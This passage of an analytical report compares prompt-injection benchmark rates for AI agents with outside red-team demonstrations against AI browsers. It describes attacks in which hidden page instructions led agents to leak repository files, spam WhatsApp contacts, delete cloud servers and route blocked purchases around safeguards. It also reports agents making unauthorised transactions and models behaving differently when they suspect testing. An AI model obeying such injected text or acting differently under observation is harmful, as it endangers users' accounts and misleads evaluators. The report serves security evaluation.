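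What remains of the gap for Opus 5 probably comes from correlation between attempts. Some scenarios are easier to attack than others, so once an attacker has failed several times in one scenario, the next attempt there is also more likely to fail. The benchmark calculates the probability for each scenario and then takes the average:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big[1-(1-p_s)^k\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the number of scenarios and $p_s$ is the probability that one attempt succeeds in scenario $s$. Suppose that attempts succeed 5.6% of the time in one of the 28 scenarios and never in the other 27. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.2%. With fifteen attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeds in the weak scenario 58% of the time, for an average of 2.1% across all 28. This is close to the published result, although many other patterns would fit equally well.

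The gap can become very large when attempts succeed more often or the attacker has more of them.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan, July | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan, September | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, July | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
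| Opus 4.6, Shade, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 attempts. But the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which equals 11 out of 14. Later versions of this test have 14 scenarios, and if the earlier one did too, all 200 attempts failed in three of them. With safeguards, the rate was 57.1%, or 8 out of 14.

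Correlation between attempts lowers the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once, but it also means that an attack that has worked once is likely to work again. In the July browser test, independent attempts with a 3.7% success rate would have produced at least one success in about 40 of the 129 scenarios. Attacks actually succeeded in 11 scenarios, with an average of more than four successes in each.

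An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so their fifteenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first. Their overall success rate can therefore be higher than the formula predicts. Results for a fixed list of attacks aren't enough to calculate that rate.

In Anthropic's September coding tests, a stronger attacker succeeded far more often. The original version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in every scenario. The probes lowered this to 18.21% of attempts, but every scenario still had at least one success. Anthropic regards this attacker as a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because it was trained on the same scenarios used to test it. The September computer-use tests used only the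 older version of Shade, which succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%). That rate could also rise sharply against a better attacker.

### Outside tests of commercial browsers

An AI browser usually works inside the user's signed-in accounts, so an attacker who controls the agent may gain access to all of them. Ordinary browsers limit this damage through the same-origin policy, which prevents one website from interfering with another. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* explains that the policy is less effective when an agent can act on several sites for the user. For example, a malicious page that can't access the user's email directly might get the agent to open it.

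In June 2026, the security firm LayerX tested six browsers and browser extensions, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). A malicious page convinced the agents that they were playing a game in which the usual rules didn't apply, then sent them to the user's private code repository. All six copied a harmless file, which LayerX used in place of real login credentials, and passed it to the attacker. None flagged this as a violation of its rules.

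LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas and that Anthropic's attempted fix failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of the other three products, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, didn't respond.

In August, the security firm Zenity presented at the Black Hat conference more than 20 issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. In one demonstration described by Gulf News, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden instructions on the page made the agent message all of the user's WhatsApp contacts and ask them to sign up too, so the attack could spread from one user to the next.

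SC Media describes several other attacks. Comet gave the attackers control of a whole computer after it received a malicious calendar invitation, and Anthropic's extension sent phishing emails without the user's knowledge. In Chrome, the researchers made Gemini delete rented servers from a cloud account. They also planted false entries in every product's browsing history, which the agents can summarise.

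Google fixed everything Zenity reported and paid the researchers $1,000. Perplexity fixed the flaw that exposed the user's local files. According to SC Media, the companies other than Google said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, didn't think them worth fixing or had seen them before. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and extended the same protections to browsing in its newer ChatGPT app. It was already planning to discontinue Atlas on 9 August.

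The two reports disagree about which product resisted attacks best. SC Media says Chrome with Gemini was the only one to do well, while Gulf News says the researchers found the strongest protections in Atlas. Zenity looked for flaws product by product and didn't run the same set of attacks on each, so its findings don't support a precise ranking.

### How both kinds of result can be true

A benchmark averages over many attacks, including the failures, while a security researcher needs only one that works. LayerX was demonstrating one particular method, so its six successes in six products don't mean that all attacks succeed. Anthropic's 3.7% is an average over malicious pages, most of which never worked on Opus 5, though a few worked almost half the time. A researcher who found one of those few could give a convincing demonstration against a model with a very good average.

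Researchers can also look for weaknesses that a fixed set of attacks doesn't cover. Zenity got past Atlas's filters partly by mixing its own instructions with the user's request. The attack success rate on a benchmark with nothing similar gives little information about this kind of attack.

The demonstrations tested whole products, which can fail even when the model or its safeguards behave as intended. In one of Zenity's tests, Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon basket, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order, which it did without any injected instructions. In a test of Atlas alone, the blocked purchase would have counted as a successful defence.

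A product can also be safer than its model. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests on its own, but in only 7.4% with the OpenAI product's instructions on when to ask the user first. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tests measured the agents' own mistakes rather than injections, but they show how much the rest of a product can change the result.

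Some of the demonstrations may involve older versions. Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026, six months before Anthropic released Opus 5 and about seven months before the public presentation. Neither SC Media nor Gulf News names the models behind the products, so the demonstrations can't show that the same attacks would work on Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The companies have since fixed some of the flaws.

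The benchmarks differ from everyday use in ways that can make an agent look weaker or stronger than it is. Developers deliberately expose the agent to an attack and often give the attacker many attempts, while most real pages contain no injection and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. Anthropic also checked the successful attacks in its September browser test by hand and found that all of them involved low-severity scenarios. But a real attacker can show the same text to many agents at once. If 10,000 agents read injections that succeed 0.1% of the time on average, about ten will follow them. If they all read the same injection, the number could be close to zero or in the thousands, because an attack that works on one copy of a model often works on others.

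Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its test results will overstate its robustness.

### No published results for altered pixels

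The system cards for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra report no prompt injection or vision tests that use adversarial perturbations. The attacks in Anthropic's browser tests can reach the model through screenshots, but Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in what the agent reads, which excludes altered images that contain no instruction. OpenAI tests its model on images paired with requests it should refuse, which covers misuse by the user but not a seller who alters a product photograph.

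The low injection rates don't show how these agents would respond to an altered photograph. Perturbed images misled earlier production models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in chats. Anthropic's safeguards check for injected instructions and dangerous actions, and an attack through a product photograph may involve neither.
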